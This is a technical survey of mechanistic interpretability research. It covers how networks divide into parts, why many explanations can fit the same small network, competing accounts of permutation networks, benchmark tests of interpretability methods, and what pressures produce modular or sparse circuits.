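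| Grade | Permitted change | Hidden values | How to separate the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| unit-level | renumber the neurons | (5, 6) | one neuron each |
| orthogonal | rotate the activations | (11, −1) | their sum is twice 5, their difference twice 6 |
| linear | also stretch and skew them, within limits | (5, 11) | keep the first, then subtract it from the second |

In the orthogonal case, both neurons depend on both numbers, but the two numbers lie along directions at right angles. In the linear case, the directions are not at right angles, so no rotation can separate the two numbers. Each grade includes the ones above it. Examining single neurons would reveal two separate parts only in the first network.

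Saha and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks at once. They then searched for two groups of directions, one for each of two tasks, and removed each group while the network ran. Their score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative. For example, if the intended drops are 0.60 and 0.50 and the unintended drops are 0.10 and 0.05, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

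Two of the paired tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli, have nothing obvious in common. The table compares networks with two activation functions, softplus (a smoothed ReLU) and tanh, which maps a unit's total input to a value between −1 and 1.

| Grade | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| unit-level | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
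| linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers had concluded from studying single neurons that the tanh networks lack separate parts. A search for the best grouping of neurons still scored only 0.08, but rotation revealed a clear separation. In another experiment, networks received motion and colour together and had to output one or the other. The score was close to zero even after rotation, and only the linear grade separated the two.

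A flexible enough transformation might create a separation that the network does not have. Saha and colleagues checked for this on the motion and colour networks. Their learned transformations scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.001 for random transformations with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for transformations learned from shuffled answers. The separation is evidently a property of the networks.

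They report similar results for larger networks. In an image network, they looked for one group of directions for a picture's content and another for its artistic style. A picture's nearest neighbours shared its style 16 times as often in the style directions as in the content directions. With whole neurons instead of directions, the ratio was only 1.1. They also separated grammar from meaning in language models, where Niu and colleagues had found no reliable division between layers.

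The abstract describes these results as ablations too, but for image and language models the paper only measures which items lie close together. Like a probe, this measurement shows that the information can be read out separately, not that the network uses it separately. The difference matters in the motion and colour networks, where a single direction for each signal predicted its strength quite well, yet removing that direction lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

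These results support dividing a network into rank-one pieces, which can read and write along any direction, rather than into neurons. They don't show that every task has its own part. When Saha and colleagues paired the comparison of two stimuli with a version that adds a delay, the best score was 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks. Both tasks need the same comparison, so a network that uses one mechanism for both should score poorly. That mechanism could be a separable subtask, but a search for one part per task can't identify it as one shared part.

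## When several decompositions fit the same network

Saha and colleagues found separate parts in some networks only after rotating or stretching the activations, so an analyst's findings depend partly on which transformations they allow. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search the candidate explanations exhaustively, and counted how many passed the tests researchers normally use. In their main example, more than 45,000 passed, so the tests could not single out one explanation.

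### Counting explanations for a tiny network

The network in that example computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One uses a "not both" gate and a "neither" gate, and outputs 1 when "not both" is 1 and "neither" is 0.

Analysts can look for such steps in two orders. In a circuit-first search, they find a subset of the network that produces the behaviour and then work out what each part does, as Wang and colleagues did with names in GPT-2. In an algorithm-first search, they propose an algorithm and then look for the activations that hold its intermediate values, as in the search for a board in Othello-GPT.

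For the circuit-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They kept the 85 subsets that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. Then they listed the logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations. This gave 45,543 complete interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

One set of activations from a simplified neuron can fit two different gates. To treat a neuron as a gate, the analyst picks a cut-off and counts any activation above it as 1.

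| Inputs | Activation | Gate value, cut-off 0.25 | Gate value, cut-off 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron is a "not both" gate with the lower cut-off and a "neither" gate with the higher one. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one real circuit, whose two first-layer neurons can each be read either way. In half of the interpretations, the first neuron is "not both" and the second is "neither", and in the other half the labels are swapped.

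The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Some of the 24 interpretations differ only in the output gate, which is either "not the first value" or "the second value but not the first". These two gates give different answers only when both incoming values are 0, which never happens in this circuit. The two readings of the first layer also conflict only because a gate's output must be 0 or 1. Saying that each neuron encodes how many inputs are 1 would be consistent with both readings. The 85 circuits are harder to reconcile because they use different neurons and connections.

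The algorithm-first search needs a score for how well an algorithm fits. The usual one is interchange intervention accuracy, which applies activation patching to the algorithm and the network in parallel. The analyst chooses two inputs, a base and a source. They run the algorithm on the base, but give one intermediate step the value it has on the source. Then they run the network on the base, but give the neurons assigned to that step the activations they have on the source. The score is

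accuracy = (pairs of base and source with matching outputs) / (all pairs of base and source).

XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Suppose the base is 0 and 1, the source is 1 and 1, and the step is "not both". On the base, "not both" is 1 and "neither" is 0, so the algorithm outputs 1. On the source, "not both" is 0, and putting this value into the base run changes the output to 0. The network matches on this pair if its output also changes to 0.

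Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on their main network. Both fitted perfectly, with 159 ways of assigning their steps to neurons. On another XOR network, they tried all 56 formulas up to a certain length, and four fitted perfectly.

As hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one assignment of steps to neurons. Keeping only the simplest explanations did not narrow them to one.

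Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging, because large networks use the same neurons for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its final layers. But those layers have only three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about wider layers.

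### Mappings that can fit anything

In the XOR experiments, each intermediate step had its own neurons. Most analysts don't require this, because a quantity can lie along any direction in the activations. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the standard method, distributed alignment search, which rotates the base and source activations, swaps one part of the result, and rotates back. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network, to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's.

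*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task if any reversible function φ can replace the rotation. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every possible output can be reached from some activation in each layer.

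The trick is roughly as follows. Suppose φ turns the base activations into two parts, (b₁, b₂), and the source activations into (s₁, s₂). After a swap, the network continues from

h′ = φ⁻¹(s₁, b₂).

The combination (s₁, b₂) usually doesn't arise from any real input, so nothing determines which activations it should correspond to. The function can map it to whichever activations make the network give the output the algorithm requires. The function then works like Block's list of conversations, with an entry for every pair of inputs.

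Sutter and colleagues showed that this is a practical problem too. Their task was to choose the right name at the end of a sentence, and their algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. On Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, a flexible enough mapping reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained model.

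The theorem does not guarantee that a mapping learned from some examples will work on others. In a different experiment, one algorithm never scored much above 50 per cent, and Sutter and colleagues suspect their mapping was too small for that algorithm. Still, a perfect score on a random network must come from the mapping, so the mapping could also explain a perfect score on a trained network.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes this as plausible for language models and reports no known nonlinear variable that affects their output. One model's representation of the Othello board looked nonlinear until Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares. But the restriction may not work for every network, because small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences seem to store them nonlinearly.

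Linear mappings can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. Its value is −1 if the subject of the sentence is a man and 1 if the subject is a woman, and it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Elsewhere, the model has a direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

Suppose this direction has a value of −0.5 for a singular subject, and the model writes "are" when the value is positive. A mapping can describe the two values by their sum and difference, as the matrix M does in the first section.

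| | Gender neuron | Verb direction | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| source: "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| base with the source's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

After the swap, the verb direction is positive and the model writes "are". After the reverse swap, it writes "is". Every swap between a man and a woman therefore fits the absurd rule that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones.

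The mistake is easy to catch here because the unaltered model writes "is" after both subjects. This check doesn't work for arithmetic, since every correct algorithm gives the same sums. Sutter and colleagues report that distributed alignment search, using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations, found such spurious features in pretrained models for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. So a high score from a learned linear mapping is not enough to establish that a model has, say, a separate step for carrying.

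*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related formal point that exact agreement under intervention does not determine where the network represents each value. To determine that, an analyst also has to assign each value its own block of variables.

Others accept several explanations. When Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a swap can activate a pathway the network does not normally use, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation relying on such a pathway can still predict and control what the network does. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously and point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same results. Accepting several explanations is reasonable for someone who only needs to steer a network, but it means giving up on strong equivalence,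 which requires an explanation to match the steps the network takes.

### Three accounts of permutation networks

Researchers disagreed about networks trained on permutations for a different reason. Each side had described the neurons correctly, but neither had a complete explanation.

A permutation rearranges a set of objects. The networks receive two permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, which make 14,400 pairs. With three objects, there are only six permutations.

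| Objects 1, 2 and 3 move to places | Movement of a triangle | Trace | Place of object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | flip | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | flip | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | turn | −1 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | flip | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | turn | −1 | 1 |

The accounts rely on two notions from group theory, both visible in the table:

- A representation gives every permutation a matrix, so that doing one permutation after another corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For three objects, the matrices can be the turns and flips of an equilateral triangle with numbered corners. The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.
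- A subgroup is a set of permutations that never leads outside itself when its members follow one another. The two permutations that leave object 3 in place form a subgroup. Combining both of them with some fixed permutation gives a coset. Here, one family of cosets consists of the three pairs that send object 3 to the same place.

*A Toy Model of Universality* gave the first account in 2023. It claims that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, a and b, and multiplies them. For each candidate answer c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix of the permutation that undoes c, and takes the trace. If c is right, the product is the identity matrix and the trace has its maximum, which is 2 in the table. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so this method generalises the Clock.

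The evidence looked strong. In the main network, trained on permutations of five objects, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. One assigns each permutation 1 or −1, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. The researchers could extract the product matrices from the hidden layer almost exactly. Removing the directions for the 4 × 4 matrices raised the loss from nearly zero to 7.55, worse than guessing.

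Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and came to a different conclusion. They found that most neurons' total inputs, before the ReLU, took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

Here is how such a neuron could work with three objects. Its job is to detect whether object 1 ends up in place 3. The first permutation moves object 1 to some place k, and the second moves whatever is in some place m to place 3. Object 1 ends up in place 3 only if k and m are the same. Let places 1, 2 and 3 have the values 2, 0 and −2, and let the neuron compute

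ReLU[value of m − value of k].

If k and m match, the result is 0. If m is 1 and k is 2, the result is 2, so object 1 has certainly not reached place 3. But if m is 2 and k is 1, the total is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. A positive output therefore rules out one move, but an output of 0 is inconclusive, so other neurons have to supply the missing information.

Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons did no harm, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which would turn that −2 into a 2 instead of discarding it. As predicted, this lowered the loss, even though the networks had never trained with that function. They concluded that the logits match the traces only because the network counts the cosets that an answer shares with the right one. They found no sign that the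 network multiplies matrices, except in the representation that uses single numbers.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in all the networks they examined. However, the first account left the ReLU step unexplained. The second did not specify which values the neurons should give to each coset, or how strongly each neuron should affect each answer. Many choices fit the second account, including some that would produce a network that performs badly.

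Wu and colleagues found the missing structure in sets of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For the triangle, the set is the three arrows from the centre to the corners, because every turn or flip moves each corner to where some corner was. The network has a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set, and that pair also determines the neuron's effect on the output.

With three objects there are nine neurons, one for each combination of an object and a final place. The arrows to different corners are 120 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of −½. So each unit of a neuron's activation subtracts 1 from the logit of every candidate that makes the neuron's move and adds ½ to the logits of all the others.

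With the values 2, 0 and −2, the nine activations add up to 8 whatever the inputs are. The neurons for the moves in the right answer are all inactive, so the right answer loses nothing and scores 8 × ½ = 4. Each of the five wrong answers includes at least one move that an active neuron rules out. Their scores are 1, 1, −2, −2 and −2, so the right answer always beats the best of them by 3.

This account also explains a puzzling result from 2023, that networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. For five objects, the standard representation needs only 5 vectors, and therefore at least 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and at least 10² = 100 neurons.

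### A proof as a test

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test than removing or altering neurons. They reasoned that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove something about its accuracy without trying every input. Their program does this in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads in that network. The lead is the same for every pair of inputs, as in the triangle example, so checking one pair is enough.
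3. For each pair of inputs, it calculates a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the limit. The real network must be right on all of these.

If the lead is 3 and the limit for some pair is 2, the real network's answer is certainly correct. If the limit is 3.5, the proof fails for that pair, even if the network is right. A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, but it makes the limits large and the proven accuracy low.

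They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects, and all of them were almost perfectly accurate. Trying every input took 2.2 seconds per network on average, compared with 0.75 seconds for the proof. The time saved grows with the number of permutations. With six objects and the same number of neurons, trying every input would take about 216 times as long as with five, and the proof about 36 times as long.

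| Networks and explanation | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|
| all 100, cosets alone | 0% |
| all 100, sets of vectors | 50.4% |
| the 55 with no visible departure from the explanation | 91.7% |

The average was 50.4 per cent because the proof guaranteed nearly 100 per cent accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the neurons did not share one set of values for the places. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, so training had probably settled on a poorer solution. Others lacked the neurons for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as Yip and colleagues found for modular addition.

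Networks with the same task, design and near-perfect accuracy therefore do not all work the same way. The proofs revealed this, although every network showed both patterns that the earlier accounts described.

A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because someone has to translate an informal explanation into a program and may do it too cautiously. Wu and colleagues accept that this could partly explain why the coset account scored zero. A successful proof shows that one compact description matches the network closely, but not that no other description would. Proofs of this kind also rely on a task with perfect symmetry, and nobody has an exact definition of the right answer for most of what a language model does.

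### Systems with a known design

Another way to judge a method is to try it on a system that somebody designed. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this for neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors that was used in early home computers and game consoles. The "behaviours" they studied were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

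Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a chip and checked whether each of three games still started. Some removals stopped only Donkey Kong, although no part of the chip is devoted to that game. The transistors form general-purpose parts such as adders and registers, and a transistor can matter to one game because the other two do not need it during the test. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the chip has no part for brightness. Their methods found real effects but did not reveal how the chip is organised, and more data would not have helped, because they could already record every transistor.

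Researchers can build a neural network whose decomposition they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. Because the program lists every step, researchers can easily check an analyst's answer against it. Conmy and colleagues report that their automatic circuit search fully recovered the circuit in a toy model.

But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Each variable has its own direction, and most weights are zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained networks to implement the programs in their benchmark, *InterpBench* (2024). The networks score well if swapping activations has the effect expected from the program, and if the parts outside the planned circuit don't affect the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network.

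*MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests methods on both a planted network and ordinary language models. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each connection's importance from gradients or learned which connections to keep. Distributed alignment search was best at locating intermediate values. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are artificial units similar to those in the replacement model for Claude, did no better than plain neurons.

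The result for distributed alignment search calls for some caution. Nobody planted the intermediate values in the ordinary language models, so the benchmark has to score methods by whether swaps have the predicted effect. Distributed alignment search is trained to produce that effect, and spurious features can produce it too.

If a method misses a planted circuit, there is little reason to trust it on an ordinarily trained network. But finding the circuit is only limited evidence that the method will work on such a network. A planted circuit usually has one part for each job, while ordinary training produces backup heads, overlapping rules and parts that oppose the right answer. A benchmark without these features cannot test how a method handles them. Even when one algorithm has been planted, a different one may pass the same tests, as the XOR networks suggest.

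It is just as useful to test a method on a network for which the proposed explanation is known to be wrong. The random Pythia models were one such test, and Wu and colleagues ran another on a permutation network that could not be using the coset method. They repeated the interventions that had persuaded Stander and colleagues, and the results pointed in the same direction as the original ones.

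## Why the predicted and the recovered decompositions differ

Some recovered decompositions are uncertain because the usual tests are weak, but the recovered decompositions differ from the predicted ones in similar ways across systems. The table compares the main cases. Its last column grades each recovery as readable (the weakest), used, or explained (the strongest).

| System | Scored on | Predicted | Recovered | Grade reached |
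|---|---|---|---|---|
| binary adder | correct digits | logic gates that pass carries | one weighted sum, then waves | explained in the first layer |
| tone circuit | different outputs for two tones | clock, counter and comparison | unknown timer, then oscillations that settle into an answer | explained except for the timer |
| modular addition | correct remainder | add, then subtract p if necessary | angles on circles of several frequencies | explained, with disputes about the middle step |
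| Othello | next move | track colours, then search for legal moves | "mine" and "yours", with many overlapping rules | used |
| chess | a search's choices and game results | patterns or look-ahead | future moves that influence the choice | used |
| Sokoban | boxes on targets, few steps | a plan, perhaps from a search | paths that grow from boxes and targets | largely explained |
| BERT | hidden words | fixed steps from word classes to coreference | that order on average, at best | readable |
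| GPT-2, names | next token | pick the name that isn't the subject | pick the name that occurs once, with backup and opposing heads | used, partly explained |
| Claude, rhymes | mainly next token | choose the rhyme at the end of the line | rhyme chosen at the line break in some poems | used |
| language models, sums | mainly next token | stored answers or carrying | rules of thumb, waves, a rough size with an exact last digit | used, partly explained |
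| small language model, "her crown" | next token | expect a possessive, mark the owner as female | two such routes and about 144 unexplained pieces | used |

Analysts were better at predicting what a system would keep track of than how it would do its task. They predicted, roughly correctly, that the Othello network would track the board, the Sokoban network would plan its pushes, and the small language model would pass on a signal for femaleness before writing "her". Correct outputs depend on these quantities, so a system that copes with unfamiliar inputs needs something equivalent to them. It doesn't need a carry to add 36 and 59, because the answer depends on the two numbers and a carry appears only when they are added one column at a time.

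### Dividing intelligence in advance

In his 1991 essay *Intelligence without Representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that nobody understood intelligence well enough to divide it correctly in advance, which is a general reason to expect wrong predictions. Researchers were building separate modules for vision, reasoning and planning, assuming these would one day fit together. Brooks thought the researchers had probably chosen the wrong modules, and that even with the right ones they wouldn't know what information should pass between them. He preferred to build simple but complete robots and add one behaviour at a time, each connecting sensing directly to action.

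Thompson and colleagues evolved a robot controller that fits this view. Its circuit took echo pulses directly from two sonars and drove two motors so that the robot avoided walls. The circuit had only a tiny memory and a few one-bit stores, and the researchers did not give it a separate step for locating the walls.

The Othello case supports Brooks's point about what passes between modules. Programmers would correctly expect a board and a search for legal moves, but they would probably pass colours between them, whereas the network passes "mine" and "yours". His diagnosis fits addition less well. People understand addition completely, but analysts guessed the wrong steps because they misjudged the network.

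Brooks also held that explicit models of the world are mostly a hindrance, because a robot can look at the world again instead. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, replied that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but that a creature without concepts is limited in what it can do. The game networks support Kirsh's view, because the chess and Sokoban networks store moves they have not yet made even though they receive the whole board before every move.

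### Steps that are cheap for the system

A person adding two long numbers can handle only one column at a time, but a network layer can add all the columns at once, as the binary adder did. The modular addition networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, which wrap around, so they don't need a separate step to subtract the modulus. The Sokoban network can easily extend paths from all the boxes and targets at the same time, which would be laborious for a person. Thompson's circuit relied on delays and probably stray capacitance, which digital designers try to prevent from affecting how a circuit behaves.

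This explanation covers most of the numerical cases, but once a network turns out to use an operation, it is tempting to say the operation was easy for it to implement. A fairer test keeps the task and changes the architecture. The modular addition networks with constant attention provide this test. There, the change in architecture affected which part of the network did the multiplying more than it affected the general method.

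Some recovered decompositions don't fit the explanation that training favors operations that take little computation. Baeumel and colleagues found partly separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in language models, much like the columns taught at school, although the models could have computed the whole sum with waves. Claude sometimes chooses a rhyme before it starts the line, as many poets do. The explanation also doesn't account for the attention heads in GPT-2 that lower the score of the right name, since leaving them out would take even less computation.

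### A different frame of reference

Several predictions named roughly the right subtask but described it from an observer's point of view. Analysts of Othello-GPT looked for black and white pieces before they found "mine" and "yours". Analysts of the multiplication network listed its numbers in the usual order before Nguyen tried discrete logarithms. Thompson set out to separate two frequencies, but his circuit measured the length of each pulse.

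These are the mildest differences, because changing the labels often makes the predicted decomposition fit again. With new labels, the programmer's two subtasks fit Othello-GPT, and multiplication becomes the kind of addition analysts had already studied. But relabelling doesn't always work, since no choice of labels would make the binary adder pass carries from one position to the next.

In other cases the obvious frame was correct. The Sokoban network has channels for "right" and "down", and Jenner and colleagues guessed correctly that Leela's network would store information about a future move at that move's landing square. Both networks keep separate numbers for every square of the board, so their designers had partly chosen the frame.

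### Rules that are good enough

A score penalises only the mistakes a system makes in training. GPT-2 can therefore pick the name that occurs once, and Claude can use a rough estimate of a sum's size if it has worked out the last digit. Leela's late preference for safe moves probably helps in most positions and fails mainly when the winning move is a sacrifice.

Researchers can test this explanation, because a partial rule should fail where it differs from the full one. GPT-2 made far more mistakes when an extra sentence repeated the correct name. The Sokoban network, trained on small boards, failed on long zigzags because its path values faded.

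Modular addition is the main exception, because the network first memorised answers that were good enough for its training pairs, then replaced them with a method that works for all pairs. It did so under weight decay, which penalises large weights regardless of the network's outputs.

### Watches, rooms and near-decomposability

Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, expected complex systems to have separable parts because such systems are easier to assemble, which has little to do with how well they perform. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he illustrates this with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and makes a watch from ten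 of the larger ones. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

Suppose there is one chance in a hundred of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. His shortcut overstates the ratio somewhat. The average number of additions needed to complete n parts without interruption is

(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01,

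which is about 2.3 million for Tempus's 1,000 parts and 10.6 for each of Hora's 111 assemblies. The ratio is therefore nearer 2,000, which is still quite enough to ruin Tempus.

Simon concludes that evolution will reach complex forms much faster if it can build them from stable simpler ones. He calls the resulting systems nearly decomposable, meaning that parts interact strongly within each subsystem and weakly, but not negligibly, across subsystems. His example is a well-insulated building whose rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room are at almost the same temperature while the rooms still differ, so one thermometer per room is enough to measure the temperatures in the building.

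Llama's method for months fits this picture well, since it has an adder and a separate step that converts the total into a month. But weak interactions can add up, as they did when an adversary varied the pieces outside the six-piece circuit for "her". The unexplained sets of heads in GPT-2's name circuit are also hard to reconcile with neat subsystems.

The watchmaker argument does not carry over well to these systems. Backpropagation adjusts a complete network, which stays intact between steps. Thompson's procedure copied the best circuit unchanged into each new generation. Neither process loses unfinished work as Tempus did, so subassemblies do not offer the same advantage.

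### Nothing in the score asks for separate parts

An ordinary performance score does not favor a network with one part per job over a tangled network with the same outputs, and it does not penalize duplicate parts. GPT-2 can therefore keep backup heads for names, and several heads in the Goodfire model can share the job of attending to recent tokens. Many of Othello-GPT's rules overlap.

Ordinary training sometimes produces separate parts. Lepori and colleagues found them in most of the networks they tested. Some networks also use one copy of a part where they could have two, as with Llama's shared adder and the single board in networks trained on two versions of Othello. No term in the score forbids a second copy, but limited size or weight decay may discourage duplicates indirectly. To find out what produces separate parts, researchers have changed the pressures during evolution or training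 and examined the resulting networks.

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved networks while varying the goal. One of their tasks uses an artificial retina of eight pixels, and each half may show an "object", meaning one of a set of patterns. Under one goal, a network has to report whether both halves show objects. Under the other, it has to report whether either half does. Networks that evolved under alternating goals developed separate parts, while those with a constant goal did not.

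Separate parts would make it easier for a network to adapt when its goal changes. Suppose a left detector and a right detector each give 1 for an object and 0 otherwise, and an output unit adds the two. With a threshold of 1.5, the unit responds only when there are objects on both sides. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it respond to an object on either side. A network with separate detectors needs to change only that one number to switch goals, but a network that mixes the two sides together may have to change many. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later reduced the effect to a model that can be solved mathematically. The model also suggests why varying goals can speed up evolution.

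Changing goals don't always increase modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes a model with alternating targets in which modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters, even when only half of the genes were involved in the changing task.

### Charging for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal constant and instead varied whether selection favoured short connections. They evolved networks to detect objects on both sides of the retina for 25,000 generations, with 50 runs for each condition. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible patterns that a network classified correctly. In the other, selection also favoured short connections, but only a quarter of the time.

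The quantity Q measures how modular a network is. It is based on the division of the network into parts for which the number of connections inside parts most exceeds the number expected in a random network with equally many connections. A larger excess gives a higher Q.

| | Score only | Score and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| runs with left and right inputs in separate parts | 0% | 56% |
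| runs with a node that solves each half | 0% | 39% |
| median share of patterns correct | 98% | 100% |
| generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |

(The last row comes from further runs, in which every network had already reached a perfect score on "both".) Clune and colleagues also searched for the highest-scoring network at each combination of modularity and connection cost. They found networks with perfect scores at almost every combination, including some with low modularity and high connection cost. This is direct evidence for the explanation, because these networks have the same score but different connection costs.

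High modularity doesn't prove that a network has separate subtasks. Clune and colleagues also trained networks to detect whether any four pixels are on, a task that does not divide into left and right. The connection cost raised modularity there too, though less. Clusters in the wiring can therefore appear even when the task gives them no obvious separate jobs. The left-right split is better evidence of subtasks than the modularity score Q, but it was absent from 44 per cent of the runs with a connection cost.

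Whether a system develops separate parts depends on how its connections are changed as well as on the score. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) compared mutations that add a random number to a connection with mutations that multiply it by a random number. Multiplication leaves a connection of zero at zero and changes a tiny one only slightly, so networks gradually collect connections that do nothing. When specific groups of inputs affected specific groups of outputs, multiplication produced separate parts and addition generally did not. Gradient descent also adds to the weights, so ordinary training probably lacks this source of separation.

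### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied a similar pressure to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code, and after every step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit during training until the sparsest models kept only about one weight in a thousand. When each neuron has so few connections, a subtask cannot easily spread across the network.

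The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when every other part of the model was held at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model, which had a limit on its number of nonzero weights, were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

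The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. An engineer could have designed this circuit, and its diagram has no backups or opposing parts.

The circuit for nested lists determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It uses an average, whereas a programmer would count the open brackets. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether this average is high enough for a nested list. If each open bracket counts as 1, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05.

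Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would misclassify a very long nested list as flat, and it did. They could also make it misclassify a flat list as nested by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, so they may use the same shortcut. Sparse weights made the decomposition much easier to find. They didn't bring it closer to the programmer's, because an average was good enough for most of the training text.

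Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in 2026. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

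They also made a preliminary attempt to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

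### A job for every weight

The OpenAI study used simple tasks, and its researchers chose three circuits to examine closely because they looked simple too. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled nonzero weights without choosing a task. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text corpus the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules to describe those places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

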